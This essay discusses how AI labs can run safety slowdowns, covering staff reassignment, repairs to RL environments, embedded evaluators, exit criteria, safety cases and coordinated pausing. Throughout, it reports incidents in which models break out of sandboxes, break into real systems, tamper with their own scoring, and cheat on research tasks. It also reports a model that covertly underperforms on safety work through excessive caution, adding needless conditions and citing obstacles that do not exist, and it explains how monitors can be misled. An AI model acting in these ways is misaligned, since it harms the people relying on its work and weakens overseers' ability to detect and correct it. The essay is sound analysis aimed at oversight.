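Also in April, Anthropic stopped all changes to its production RL environments for about a month. It had been building new environments faster than it could check them. Automated tools flagged suspicious ones, but a person had to judge each one, and faults accumulated faster than staff could deal with them. The company had also found that some runs had accidentally trained on the model's chain of thought, which may teach a model to hide its real reasoning.

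During the freeze, engineers rebuilt the underlying system while the people responsible for each environment tested and repaired it. Anthropic flagged more than 10% of the environments in use. In some, the model could get a high score by cheating, and others were broken or misconfigured. The company restored each one only after fixing it. The freeze applied to changes in the environments, so it did not in itself pause training.

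In the summer, after the incidents, Anthropic stopped training unreleased models in higher-risk RL environments for several weeks. It spent that time building an automated detector for escape attempts, designed so that training would not encourage the model to evade it. By the end of August, most RL had resumed, but some high-risk environments still needed human review, and others needed a better version of the detector.

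To find out how faulty environments affect a model, Anthropic trained a model on 80 environments in which it could cheat. In simulated tests, the resulting model tended to break out of its sandbox and attack other systems. It also tampered with its own scoring and, to satisfy a grader, gave advice on making bioweapons. Neither the same model before this training nor several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved as much.

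This makes the April repairs look worthwhile, but it doesn't measure how much they helped. All 80 environments in the experiment were faulty, compared with a little over one in ten in ordinary training, and another AI model simulated the results of all the agent's actions.

More staff would not necessarily have solved the checking problem either. Anthropic found that in some cases human reviewers had dismissed correct warnings as false alarms and left faulty environments in use. A newcomer clearing a long queue of warnings could easily make the same mistake.

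### What moved in November

Anthropic made its next reassignment when it delayed the start of pretraining for its new model from November 2026 to January 2027. According to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026), Amodei said that no security incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted the decision.

Mathur reports that dozens of technical staff had moved to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards over the previous months, most of them from RL, pretraining and inference. More than 100 others were to follow, including some senior technical team leaders.

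The spring move took mostly product engineers, whose absence delays new features. The later move took people from the teams that make models more capable, so it should slow capability research more directly. It also gives the safety teams people who know how training works. Including senior leaders is a good sign, because a manager giving up staff will be tempted to send those easiest to spare.

Anthropic had several projects for them. It now requires the most sensitive models to train and run on computing clusters that few people can access, Mynavi News reports. Staff were reviewing RL environments and pretraining data to improve alignment, and replacing outside software with code written in-house, partly by Claude. They were also checking important new training methods before use, to see whether the methods would make a model less safe or harder to monitor. These checks matter because better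 methods can accumulate during the delay.

Meanwhile, Anthropic continued its smaller-scale research. Deutscher (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic’s internal safety efforts* that OpenAI took a similar step with pretraining its next flagship model.

Customers could see which products Anthropic released, but the size of the staff moves, the exit criteria, the share of faulty environments and the original November date are known only from the company. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that Anthropic alone decides when the security and alignment work is ready. The article accepts that the company moved something, because the prospectus mentioned a delay and false statements there carry legal risk.

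Even if every figure is right, the number of people moved is a poor measure of the safety work they do.

### The cost of learning

Suppose the invented lab moves 100 people to safety work for six weeks. They need three weeks to learn, and contribute nothing useful until then. Meanwhile, 25 experienced safety staff spend half their time teaching them. If the learning takes L weeks, the move produces

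100 × (6 − L) − 25 × ½ × L = 600 − 112.5L

useful person-weeks. With three weeks of learning, that is about 260. If the lab has prepared people well enough to cut the learning to one week, it is about 490. The table applies the same assumptions to pauses of other lengths.

| Length of pause | Useful person-weeks with three weeks of learning | With one week of learning |
|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | −25 | 90 |
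| 6 weeks | 260 | 490 |
| 12 weeks | 860 | 1,090 |

In a two-week pause, such as OpenAI's first pause in RL, unprepared newcomers would not finish learning the work, and the safety team would get less done than it would without them. A lab that expects short pauses should move only people it has already trained, or give newcomers jobs that need almost no training.

Unprepared people would need a pause of eight and a quarter weeks to do as much as prepared people do in six. At about $230 million a week for computing, the extra two and a quarter weeks would cost the invented lab roughly $520 million, though some of the chips could do other useful work. The longer pause would also shorten its lead by the same amount of time.

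To prepare the 100 people, the lab has to teach each of them for two weeks before the pause. Including the mentors' time, this takes 225 person-weeks, the same amount it saves during the pause. Preparation therefore moves the teaching to a time when the lab isn't giving up its lead, without reducing the total. If a person-week costs $20,000, preparation costs $4.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of the longer pause. The lab will have to pay some of this again each year as people leave and methods change.

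The learning times are guesses, and they depend on the job. An infrastructure engineer might start closing network connections on the second day, while a pretraining researcher who has never studied deception might still be learning after six weeks. The calculation also assumes that newcomers eventually work as well as the regular staff.

The invented lab's 400 safety and security staff do 2,400 person-weeks of work in six weeks without the newcomers. The newcomers add about 11% to that if they are unprepared and 20% if they are prepared. If the regular staff normally lose a tenth of their time waiting for chips or permissions, the lab could gain 240 person-weeks by removing those delays, nearly as much as it gets from 100 unprepared newcomers. The lab should remove the delays first, because doing so requires no teaching.

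### What to have ready

The lab needs a ranked list of projects before it needs more people. Each entry should include the project's leader, the access and computing power it requires, who could help, and how to tell when it is finished. Four entries might look like this.

| Project | Who could help | When it is finished |
|---|---|---|
| Close unnecessary network connections from training machines | Infrastructure and product engineers | An outside team fails to find a way out in two weeks |
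| Look for ways to cheat in RL environments | RL engineers, but not the ones who built the environments | A second person has checked each environment |
| Test monitors with planted misbehaviour | Most engineers, after a few days of training | The monitors catch an agreed share of it |
| Find out why a model attacked the wrong target | Experienced alignment researchers | The team can predict when the model will do it again |

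The lab should rank projects by how much each could reduce the danger in the time available. It will need to revise the ranking regularly as it learns of new dangers. For example, a list written in spring 2026 might easily have omitted hidden message boards between agents, which OpenAI discovered that summer.

With a skills register, the lab would know who could work on each project. The register should record each person's past work, when they last practised, and which systems they may use. Access needs particular attention because a lab often tightens security during a slowdown, as Anthropic did when it reduced permanent access to its weights. If 100 newcomers each wait a week for permission to use the systems they need, the lab loses 100 person-weeks. To avoid this delay, the lab can vet people in advance and activate their access only when the pause begins.

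The people on the register should spend a week or two each year working on a real project with the safety team they would join. They would learn where the team keeps its code and whom to ask when a test fails, which an online course wouldn't teach them, though it would be cheaper. The safety team would also find out who is good at the work.

The newcomers will need teaching when they arrive. The 25 mentors in the example will probably be among the lab's best safety researchers, and they will already be busy when an alarming result has just caused a pause. Their managers should decide beforehand which projects the mentors can put aside. Otherwise, the mentors may have to neglect the investigation into the alarming result or leave the newcomers to teach themselves.

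Pausing pretraining frees a lot of chips, but safety staff may not be able to use them. Their experiments may need a dangerous model that has to stay in a restricted cluster, or tools that the lab has just switched off. The lab should reserve some capacity in its most secure environment and check that safety projects can run there. Wider monitoring will also use some of the computing power.

Staff must also be able to move without damaging their careers. If the lab promotes people for their contribution to new models, an engineer who spends six weeks repairing servers may fall behind a colleague who spends them planning the next training run. The lab could promise to protect people's pay, bonuses and places in their old teams, and count good safety work towards promotion. Without such rules, ambitious people will avoid the register.

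People who want to return to their old work have a reason to declare that their safety project has met its exit criteria, and their old managers want them back too. So someone in the safety organisation with no stake in the next model should decide whether a team has met them.

### What six weeks can change

Six weeks is long enough for repairs that people already know how to make. During its two-week pause, OpenAI tightened network controls, expanded monitoring and strengthened alignment training, though it delayed some larger runs for longer. Anthropic spent about a month repairing its RL environments and several weeks on the new detector.

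Some repairs take even less time. In February, Anthropic noticed that Mythos Preview was writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks with no mention of a reviewer. The model was also adding excessive caveats to earn a reward meant for honesty. Anthropic went back to a version from three days earlier and changed the training environments.

Understanding why a model misbehaved often takes longer than blocking its next attempt. On 31 August, a month after Anthropic disclosed that Claude had broken into real computer systems, the company was still investigating. It suspected that the models had explained away evidence that they were on the real internet, and that they were willing to do harm to complete a narrow task. It did not yet know how far they had realised that the internet was real, or whether they had knowingly ignored the signs. A team can block the next attempt without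 these answers, but it will struggle to train the tendency out of the model.

Other problems are far too large to solve in six weeks. Amodei hopes for an extra year or two of alignment research, and six weeks is about 6–12% of that. Anthropic still has no plan for aligning superintelligence, and moving 100 engineers for six weeks is unlikely to produce one. Protection against state-backed attackers may require new buildings and hardware as well as better software.

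A deadline can encourage harmful shortcuts. If a monitor often catches a model planning to cheat, engineers could penalise the model in training each time the monitor raises an alarm. There would be fewer alarms by the end of the pause, but the model might have learned to cheat without revealing its plans, making the problem harder to detect. The lab should therefore keep some monitors out of training and use them only to check the result.

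The invented lab should give newcomers the short repairs and leave open-ended research to people who will still be doing safety work in the seventh week. It can use the pause to give those researchers more computing power and access to a new model, but it shouldn't expect them to finish by the time it ends.

### Giving some of the work to AI

AI agents need less teaching than people, and the lab can run as many as its chips allow. In August 2026, Anthropic published a study of how well agents could do alignment research. Claude worked one at a time on ten kinds of alignment failure, including deception, privacy violations and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear). For each, it searched the literature, proposed a method and training data, trained a model, tested it and tried again.

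Anthropic scored the methods by how much of the "safety gap" they closed. For example, if a model scores 60 out of 100 before training and 90 afterwards, the method has closed 30 of the 40 missing points, or 75% of the gap. Anthropic excluded methods that damaged the model's general abilities, and didn't let Claude transfer its own alignment to the model. To enforce these rules, another AI agent read every proposal before it was run.

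Claude closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. Its best methods also worked on tests it had not seen during the research, and on models up to 4.7 times as large as the ones it had worked on. It outscored 28 human safety researchers, who each had up to eight hours to devise a method.

On deception, Claude closed 85% of the gap on average, while six experienced researchers averaged 20%, but these averages exaggerate Claude's advantage. Claude made more than 150 attempts in one run and could learn from each result, whereas the people could not revise their proposals after seeing the results. Anthropic also reports that Claude's best method for deception did only 20% better than the best human one, so much of the difference in averages comes from the weaker human proposals. Anthropic treats the result mainly as support for letting Claude find promising methods that people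 then improve.

In the test most relevant to a slowdown, Anthropic had a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, try to align a stronger one, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. Sonnet tried more than 50 solutions in 60 hours. The best closed 65% of the gap using only about 2,000 training examples, while the released version of Opus, which went through Anthropic's normal process, closed 72%. A lab could run 16 searches of that length one after another in six weeks, and more if it ran several at once.

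However, Claude could work only on problems that somebody already knew how to measure. The failures it worked on were narrower than those in real use, and some rare or recent failures have no test. Anthropic checked for damage to a limited set of abilities, so others may have suffered. It also didn't test whether the improvements survive extensive RL on other tasks, which is a serious omission because Anthropic's own models had learned to cheat during RL.

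Claude was better at refining known methods than at inventing new ones. On sycophancy, 98% of its proposals used the same published technique. That makes it more useful for the repairs that fit into six weeks than for the unsolved problems.

Some of the agents also cheated. Anthropic had learned that Claude could take a test's answers from a remote server or report only its best results. Claude Opus 4.8 checked about 1,600 records of the agents' work and found attempts to cheat in 39 of them (2.4%). Anthropic thinks this check caught most attempts, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal such plans in its reasoning, but warns that later models may not.

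When a lab picks the highest score out of 50 attempts, its chance of picking a cheat is higher than the 2.4% rate, because cheating raises the score. A person should therefore repeat the winning experiment from the beginning, using tests that the agent could not reach. A few trained people could check the 16 winners from 16 searches during the pause.

On 4 November, OpenAI described a different problem with GPT-6 Astra, which did worse on coding tasks that looked like safety research. OpenAI's engineers made pairs of tasks with the same technical content but changed the names, comments and documentation so that one version looked like safety research and the other like capabilities work. Astra completed about 10% of the items on a hidden checklist in the safety version and 16% in the capabilities version, as thezvi reports in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*.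 The earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed almost no difference.

Astra would add unnecessary conditions, abandon working solutions, or report obstacles that didn't exist, rather than openly refuse. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, the gap was close to zero early in RL and grew to six percentage points as training went on. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra was strategically sabotaging the research, and thinks excessive caution is the most likely explanation. The gap fell to 0.75 points when its engineers excluded every attempt in which the model's reasoning contained even a brief ethical doubt. thezvi considers the discovery extremely alarming even if this model isn't directly dangerous.

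The effect is bad for a lab in the middle of a slowdown, whatever the motive. If Astra's results carried over to ordinary work, the lab would get nearly 40% less from it on safety work than on similar capability work, so relying on it would help capability work more. Telling Astra to be careful widened the gap by half, and people are especially likely to give that instruction during a safety pause.

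A lab can test a model for this before it needs the model, using matched tasks as OpenAI did. The lab can also keep an older model ready as a substitute. IT之家 describes an OpenAI researcher who was using Astra to study sabotage by AI models. The project made no progress for several days, then moved quickly once the researcher switched to another model.

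## Proving the slowdown and deciding when it ends

Outsiders never saw Anthropic's plan to start pretraining its next model in November, and they won't see the run begin in January. Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside the company can audit these dates. Outsiders can't tell a delay for safety from a late delivery of chips, or from a start date made up afterwards. The 14-day waiting period has the same weakness, because Amodei hasn't said that anyone will log which jobs use a new model during the wait, or publish the log.

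The objection matters most to a rival. In the earlier example, a lab that faced no penalty for carrying on would slow down only if it thought its rivals were more than 75% likely to slow down too. A lab that slows down loses just as much whether or not anyone can check, but a slowdown that nobody can check does much less to persuade a rival that it wouldn't be slowing down alone.

### What a lab could show

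| Evidence | What it can prove | What it leaves open | Trade secrets it exposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A plan lodged in advance | What the lab intended on that day | Whether the plan was realistic | The date and size of the next model, once someone opens the plan |
| Computing records | That no large training run took place | Whether smaller research continued | Size of clusters, cost and efficiency of training |
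| Staff records | That people changed projects | Whether their new work was useful | Names that rivals could recruit, and the research the lab values most |
| An assessor's report | That somebody with access checked the rest | Whether the assessor judged well | Few, if the assessor leaves out the details |

A lab can put a plan on record without revealing it. It runs the document through a hash function, a standard calculation that turns any file into a short string of characters, and publishes the string. When the lab publishes the plan months later, anyone can repeat the calculation, and the strings won't match if even one date has changed. The lab should add some random characters to the document before hashing it, or a rival could discover the date by hashing a few hundred likely plans and comparing the strings.

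A dishonest lab could file an impossibly early date and later announce a long delay, or file several plans and reveal only the convenient one. An outside assessor can prevent this by holding one plan for each quarter and comparing it with the lab's chip orders and staffing. People should also allow for the lab's usual delays. If the invented lab's recent runs started three weeks late on average, people should attribute only about three weeks of a six-week delay to safety.

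Computing records are harder to fake, because a large pretraining run occupies thousands of chips for weeks, and a company renting out the chips keeps its own records. Suppose the invented lab's next run would use $600 million of computing, and an assessor can account for all but 3% of the lab's research computing. Over six weeks, the missing 3% comes to about $41 million, which is only 7% of the run, so the lab can't have done much of it in secret. But $41 million would pay for many RL experiments, so the assessor could be far more confident about pretraining than about RL.

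Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives computing and training information as examples of what the company considers too commercially sensitive to publish. An assessor could instead publish only a ratio, for example that the lab used less than a tenth of the computing it had planned for the run.

To check staff records, the assessor could choose ten of the 100 reassigned people at random, talk to them in private and look at the code they have written since they moved. If 30 of the 100 were still doing their old jobs, the assessor would have a 98% chance of picking at least one of them.

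METR's November report on Anthropic shows that an assessor can publish dates without revealing much else. METR's researchers saw training and computing data as well as results from unreleased models, and they published the months in which three training runs ended, calling the models Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. A similar statement of when Anthropic had planned to start pretraining and when it did would answer most of the objection.

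Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but the report includes a table of the important evidence that METR's researchers could and couldn't discuss. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Fear of helping rivals is a reasonable argument for hiding research methods but not proof of a slowdown, because a rival learns very little about how to train a model from knowing when another lab wasn't training one.

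A bigger difficulty is that outside assessment is slow. METR worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and published a week later. If its researchers had started on the first day of a six-week pause and worked at that pace, they would have reported about six weeks after the pause ended. A lab that wants an assessor to confirm its slowdown while it is under way has to give the assessor access before it begins.

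### Embedded evaluators

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside a lab with access close to an employee's. In September, Amodei promised to admit such evaluators to Anthropic whatever other companies did, and called this the key step in making any pacing promise verifiable. They would check that the company followed its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess training methods as well as finished models. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* reports that they would also be free to publish, with limited confidentiality and security restrictions. Altman made the same promise for OpenAI.

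Anthropic has already published hundreds of pages about its models, but Amodei says "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*). METR's earlier reviews of Anthropic had a similar limit. For a 2025 review, METR's evidence from inside the company was existing documents, written answers and interviews with key employees. For METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions. A reviewer who works this way mostly learns about things they know to ask about, while someone with an office and a login at the company can also find things by accident.

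Amodei compared the arrangement to banking. In the United States, the Federal Reserve and other regulators keep examiners at the largest banks. These examiners work for the government, a bank can't send them away, and their agencies can order it to change its practices.

On 15 October, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of its own risk assessment teams. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture remain off limits. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR can dispute in public without revealing what they cover. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to the METR team as they would to colleagues who work on alignment risks,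 according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

These terms are much better than the ones for the November report, which came from an earlier, separate project. They were also hard to get. Reuters had reported that same week that Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted significant control over what outside reviewers could publish. The day before Anthropic's announcement, METR proposed that developers allow reviewers to interview staff privately, publish promptly, and disclose redactions and limits on their access. Other evaluators working with Anthropic have less freedom. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

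On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The assessors receive some of the resources that OpenAI's researchers use, such as source code, training data and partly trained models, depending on what each assessment needs. Apollo will have six people working at OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but concludes that the arrangement falls short of Altman's promise. He suspects that OpenAI is retreating from that promise, but hopes the pilot will lead to its being kept.

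Apollo's terms don't allow it to publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. This would matter a great deal in a slowdown. If an engineer told Apollo that a supposedly paused run was still going, Apollo would need OpenAI's confirmation or its own evidence, such as the job records, before publishing this. It could still report that OpenAI had declined to confirm something.

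thezvi thinks Anthropic has also given less than it promised, and that the original commitment has "not entirely survived contact with reality" because the labs have intellectual property to protect. Others doubt that METR could do the job even with full access. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs points out that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners with rotating staff. He expects six people to spend most of their time just keeping up with the documents.

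In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) says plainly that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges thinks the rules for accountants would probably disqualify METR as an auditor, and objects that Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority it gives METR. However, METR takes no payment for its evaluations and is funded by donations, although labs give it free use of their models (KSL, *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*).

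The bank comparison makes oversight of Anthropic look stronger than it is, because a bank examiner, unlike METR, can call on the power of the state. But METR doesn't need the power to stop a training run to say whether Anthropic has stopped one. Six people can check a date, a ratio and a sample of reassigned staff. For this limited job, the threat of losing access is the more serious weakness, and Anthropic could reduce it by agreeing that evaluators may announce any withdrawal of access on the day it happens.

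Preparing for outside scrutiny can also improve a lab's own records. After Claude models broke into real systems during tests, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. While assembling files for METR in August, its staff noticed a set of transcripts that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident. They then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as bad.

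### Four ways to end a slowdown

The lab has to write exit criteria, the conditions for resuming work, before the slowdown starts. Once it starts, everyone will know which conditions are easy to meet, and the people waiting to start the next training run will argue for those. *Coordinated Pausing*, a 2023 proposal by Alaga and Schuett, has developers pause when a model fails its evaluations and resume only if they reach certain safety thresholds. But a threshold is only one possible condition, and any condition can end the slowdown too early or too late.

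| What ends the slowdown | How it can end too soon | How it can last too long |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed date | The date arrives before the repairs work | The lab finishes early and waits anyway |
| A list of completed tasks | The list left out the real weakness | One minor task runs late |
| A demonstrated level of safety | The model recognises the test, or the lab repeats the test until it passes | A safe model fails by bad luck, or nobody can measure what matters |
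| An outsider's approval | The lab chose a friendly outsider or showed them too little | The outsider would be blamed for an accident but loses nothing by waiting |

A date is the easiest of these for a rival to understand and check. It also limits how much a lab gives up by slowing down, so managers who would refuse an open-ended slowdown may agree to one with an end date. A task list suits repairs that engineers already know how to make, but it can miss problems. Anthropic's teams met their criteria in spring while the outside evaluations remained poorly monitored.

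A condition that ends the slowdown at a demonstrated level of safety is surprisingly hard to write. Suppose the invented lab will resume only when it is 95% confident that its model attacks an unauthorised target in fewer than 1% of risky tasks. It needs about 300 tasks in a row without an attack, because a model with a 1% rate would complete 300 without one only 5% of the time. A model with a true rate of 0.5%, half the limit, would still fail this test 78% of the time. But if the lab responds by allowing ten attempts, a model with a 1% rate has a 40% chance of passing at least once. The criteria therefore have to fix the number of attempts as well as the score.

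The score may be misleading. Anthropic rebuilt part of the situation in which Claude Mythos 5 had uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of these trials, and two newer models did so in roughly 30%. The newer models acted harmfully only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. If Anthropic had required a rate below 10% before ending a slowdown, it might have kept waiting because of behaviour that would never occur on the real internet. Or the models might have learned to say that everything is a simulation, in which case waiting would have been right. Anthropic is cautious about what the result shows.

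The invented lab can combine the four conditions so that each makes up for a weakness in another. It could set a minimum of six weeks, so that nobody gains by rushing the repairs. By the end of the fifth week, staff would finish the task list and run the agreed tests once. An outside assessor would then have seven days to publish an opinion. The lab would keep another four weeks in reserve. If the tests still failed after all ten weeks, the board would have to choose in public between a longer pause and a restart with a smaller model.

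The lab should file these criteria with its plan, and any later weakening should apply only to the next slowdown. After Anthropic dropped its commitment to define the next safety level's evaluations in advance, Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* found that the company's main version history didn't explicitly mention the removal, though a marked-up document linked from the same page discussed it. Exame's *Dona do Claude adia treinamento da próxima geração de IA* (2026) reports that the goals in Anthropic's public safety roadmap can also be revised. That makes sense for a research programme, but people can't tell whether a slowdown ended properly if the list they're checking against may change next week.

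### A safety case for restarting

In September 2026, OpenAI proposed requiring a safety case for frontier training. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Other dangerous industries have used them for decades. After an explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988, Britain required offshore operators to write a safety case and have a regulator accept it.

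A safety case starts from one main claim and divides it into smaller claims that people can test. For the invented lab, the main claim might be that pretraining the next model and then training it with RL, on this cluster and with these controls, is very unlikely to cause serious harm. The claim should name the run, because nobody could test a general claim that the lab's work is safe. The four smaller claims below about subversion (covertly working against the developer's intentions) come from Apollo's assessment at OpenAI. The others concern the original alarm and the lab's own defences.

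| Claim | Evidence for it | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The lab has fixed what caused the alarm | Staff recreate the failure, and it no longer happens | It returns when they change a few details |
| Training didn't encourage subversion | A second team has checked the RL environments | Models scored well in some of them by cheating |
| Strong tests don't bring out subversion | Outside experts tried hard and failed | The model recognised the tests |
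| Models haven't attempted it in internal use | Staff searched complete records | Some records are missing |
| Monitors would detect the reasoning behind it | They caught planted examples | A model's reasoning misled them |
| Thieves can't take the weights, and staff can stop the run | Outside attackers failed, and a drill succeeded | The team finds an unguarded connection |

Anthropic's investigation of its own incidents shows how difficult these claims are to support. The company couldn't identify a single cause for Mythos 5 explaining away evidence that it was on the real internet. Its checks before release hadn't revealed misalignment that severe. Its new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour, but the monitors that read a model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because that reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated. An honest safety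 case in August would have had to rest mainly on blocking the behaviour, since Anthropic couldn't claim to understand it.

That last failure also affects the arithmetic in a safety case. Suppose a model tries something harmful in 1% of risky tasks, monitors miss 10% of attempts, and the sandbox fails to contain 5%. If these failures are independent, harm results once in 20,000 tasks. But if the reasoning that leads the model to attack also causes the monitor to misclassify the attack as harmless, the monitor catches no attempts, and harm results once in 2,000 tasks.

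Pretraining poses a further problem because the model doesn't exist yet. The lab has to argue from smaller runs and the previous model, so the case will be strongest on security and weakest on behaviour. It would be more honest to make a case that covers training only up to the first checkpoint, then write a new one there. Amodei has suggested a similar system, in which a model that reaches a capability threshold can't advance until the developer has evidence of specific safety properties.

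People can write a long safety document without thinking carefully. In 2006, a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the people who prepared it had widely assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades. A lab that has trained many models without a catastrophe could easily make the same assumption. One remedy is to pay a separate team to write the case against restarting, and to publish it alongside the case for restarting.

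### Who is satisfied in January

Anthropic has said that it will extend its delay if it isn't satisfied with the safety work in January, which is more cautious than setting a fixed end date. But it hasn't published the conditions that would satisfy it. If pretraining starts on time, outsiders won't be able to tell whether the work met a high standard or Anthropic lowered its standard to stay on schedule. With a safety case, they could at least see which claim they disagreed with.

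People can disagree about whether a company has met even a written standard. thezvi notes that after METR's November report, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, wrote that Anthropic seemed to have already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its scaling policy. Anthropic decides whether it has crossed the threshold, and McCandlish said the company would publish its own account of where it stood against the policy.

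The lab's managers know its models best, but they lose the most from a longer slowdown. An outside assessor has an incentive to wait too long, because people would blame it for approving a disaster but would hardly notice an unnecessary month of delay. A regulator could have both the authority and the independence to decide. Amodei wants regulators to be able to block internal training, but no American agency has this power yet.

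Until one does, the invented lab could give its assessor the power to delay a restart but not forbid it. If the assessor objected in writing, the lab would wait two more weeks and publish an answer to each objection before its board decided whether to restart. Two weeks of research computing cost the lab about $460 million, though it could use most of the chips for other work during the wait. The assessor could object only once per restart, so it couldn't prolong the pause indefinitely, but the board would have to justify overruling it to people who had read the objection.

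### Restarting in stages

Even a good safety case may be wrong, so the lab should restart a little at a time and learn from each step. OpenAI used smaller runs in August to check its safeguards before restarting its largest run. The invented lab could write out its whole restart sequence in advance.

| What restarts | What the lab must show first | What stops it again |
|---|---|---|
| Small training runs | Every job is on the list and has a monitor | A job that nobody listed |
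| The first tenth of pretraining | The safety case, with the assessor's opinion | An intrusion, or a model clearly more capable than small runs predicted |
| The rest of pretraining | The partly trained model matches the forecast | The same, checked at three further points |
| RL with tools | Monitors catch the agreed share of planted misbehaviour | One confirmed attempt to leave the sandbox |
| Internal use for capability research | The outside team has finished its 30 days of tests | Two independent alarms |

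The checks cost little compared with the pause. If the $600 million run takes three months, it uses about $6.6 million of computing a day. Four two-day reviews with the chips idle would cost about $53 million, less than a quarter of what one idle week costs the whole lab.

A second stop will be harder to order than the first. The staff have just spent six weeks waiting, the company has told customers that the new model is on its way, and the managers who approved the restart would have to admit that they were wrong. The stopping conditions should therefore take effect without a new decision, and anyone who wants to continue should have to justify it. After a second stop, work should go back at least one stage, with a revised safety case that explains why the first one failed. The lab should announce each stop and each restart within a day. OpenAI took three weeks to announce its October restart,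 and a rival that had slowed down in response to the stop would have kept waiting during those weeks while OpenAI was already training again.

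## Rivals, competition law and new legislation

A lab that slows down along with its rivals is better off than one that slows down alone. In the earlier example, the first gained 2 units and the second lost 6. So managers who promise to slow down only if others do have less to lose by keeping their word.

A promise to slow down that depends on what rivals do may never take effect. If two labs each promise to slow down once the other has started, both can train at full speed for years without breaking their promises. A single rival that has made no such promise can also keep the condition from being met. For example, Anthropic's duty to delay until it matches its rivals' safety arguments doesn't apply if one rival with a highly capable model has no such argument. A condition such as "comparable safeguards" is even weaker, because the lab that made the promise can decide that no other lab's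 safeguards are comparable.

### Making a conditional promise fall due

Labs can avoid waiting for each other to slow down by signing the same promise in advance and starting on the same day. If the promise takes effect only once a minimum number have signed, a lab that signs early loses nothing if too few others sign. Crowdfunding sites use this rule when they charge backers only after enough people have pledged.

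To choose the minimum, suppose the invented lab has four equally important rivals. Slowing alone gains it 4 units of safety and loses it 10, and each rival that joins adds 2 units of safety.

| Rivals that also slow | Gain in safety | Net result for the lab |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | −6 |
| 1 | 6 | −4 |
| 2 | 8 | −2 |
| 3 | 10 | 0 |
| 4 | 12 | +2 |

The lab breaks even if three rivals sign. If each of the four rivals is 80% likely to sign, independently of the others, there is an 82% chance that at least three will and a 41% chance that all four will. That seems to favour requiring a minimum of three signatories.

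However, requiring fewer labs to sign tempts some to stay out. Suppose a lab gains 5 units by carrying on while the others slow down. If the scheme needs only four of the five labs, the fifth does better by refusing. If it needs all five, a lab that refuses stops the scheme and gains nothing, so it does better by signing. But any lab can then veto the slowdown, including one whose leaders don't believe in the danger.

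If the agreement requires only that at least four labs take part, four that are a year behind could also meet that minimum without the leader slowing down. The agreement should therefore name the labs that have to take part and include a way to add any that catch up.

Alaga and Schuett's *Coordinated Pausing* proposes that AI developers test their models for dangerous capabilities and pause together if one fails. The failed model's developer pauses certain research, and the others pause related work once they hear about the failure. The developers then study the capability and put precautions in place before they resume.

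Suppose an outside team uses a rival's model to break into three of the ten systems on the invented lab's list. The rival stops pretraining its next model within two days. The team tells the other labs that a model has crossed the hacking threshold, without saying how the rival trained it, and those labs stop pretraining models of similar ability. The invented lab has to pause even if its own models are harmless, but it knows the rival can't overtake it during the pause.

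When several labs share a trigger, a false alarm at any one of them can pause them all. If five labs each test one harmless model, and the test wrongly flags 10% of such models, there is a 41% chance that at least one lab sets off an industry-wide pause. If a second, independent test with the same false-alarm rate has to confirm the result, the chance falls to 5%. A lab that has fallen behind might also welcome a pause and report a danger too readily, which is a good reason to have outsiders do the testing.

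Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of their scheme, which differ in what makes a developer pause.

| Version | Why developers pause | A difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Public pressure | The public may never hear that a model failed |
| Joint agreement | They promised each other | Competition law |
| Shared auditor | They agreed to pause if any model fails the auditor's tests | One auditor's mistake stops everybody |
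| Legal duty | The law requires it | A legislature has to pass it first |

The labs also need to agree what happens if one of them cheats. If everybody resumes at the first rumour, a misunderstanding could end the slowdown. They could give the accused lab seven days to open its computing records to an assessor, and let the others resume only if the assessor confirms the breach or the lab refuses access.

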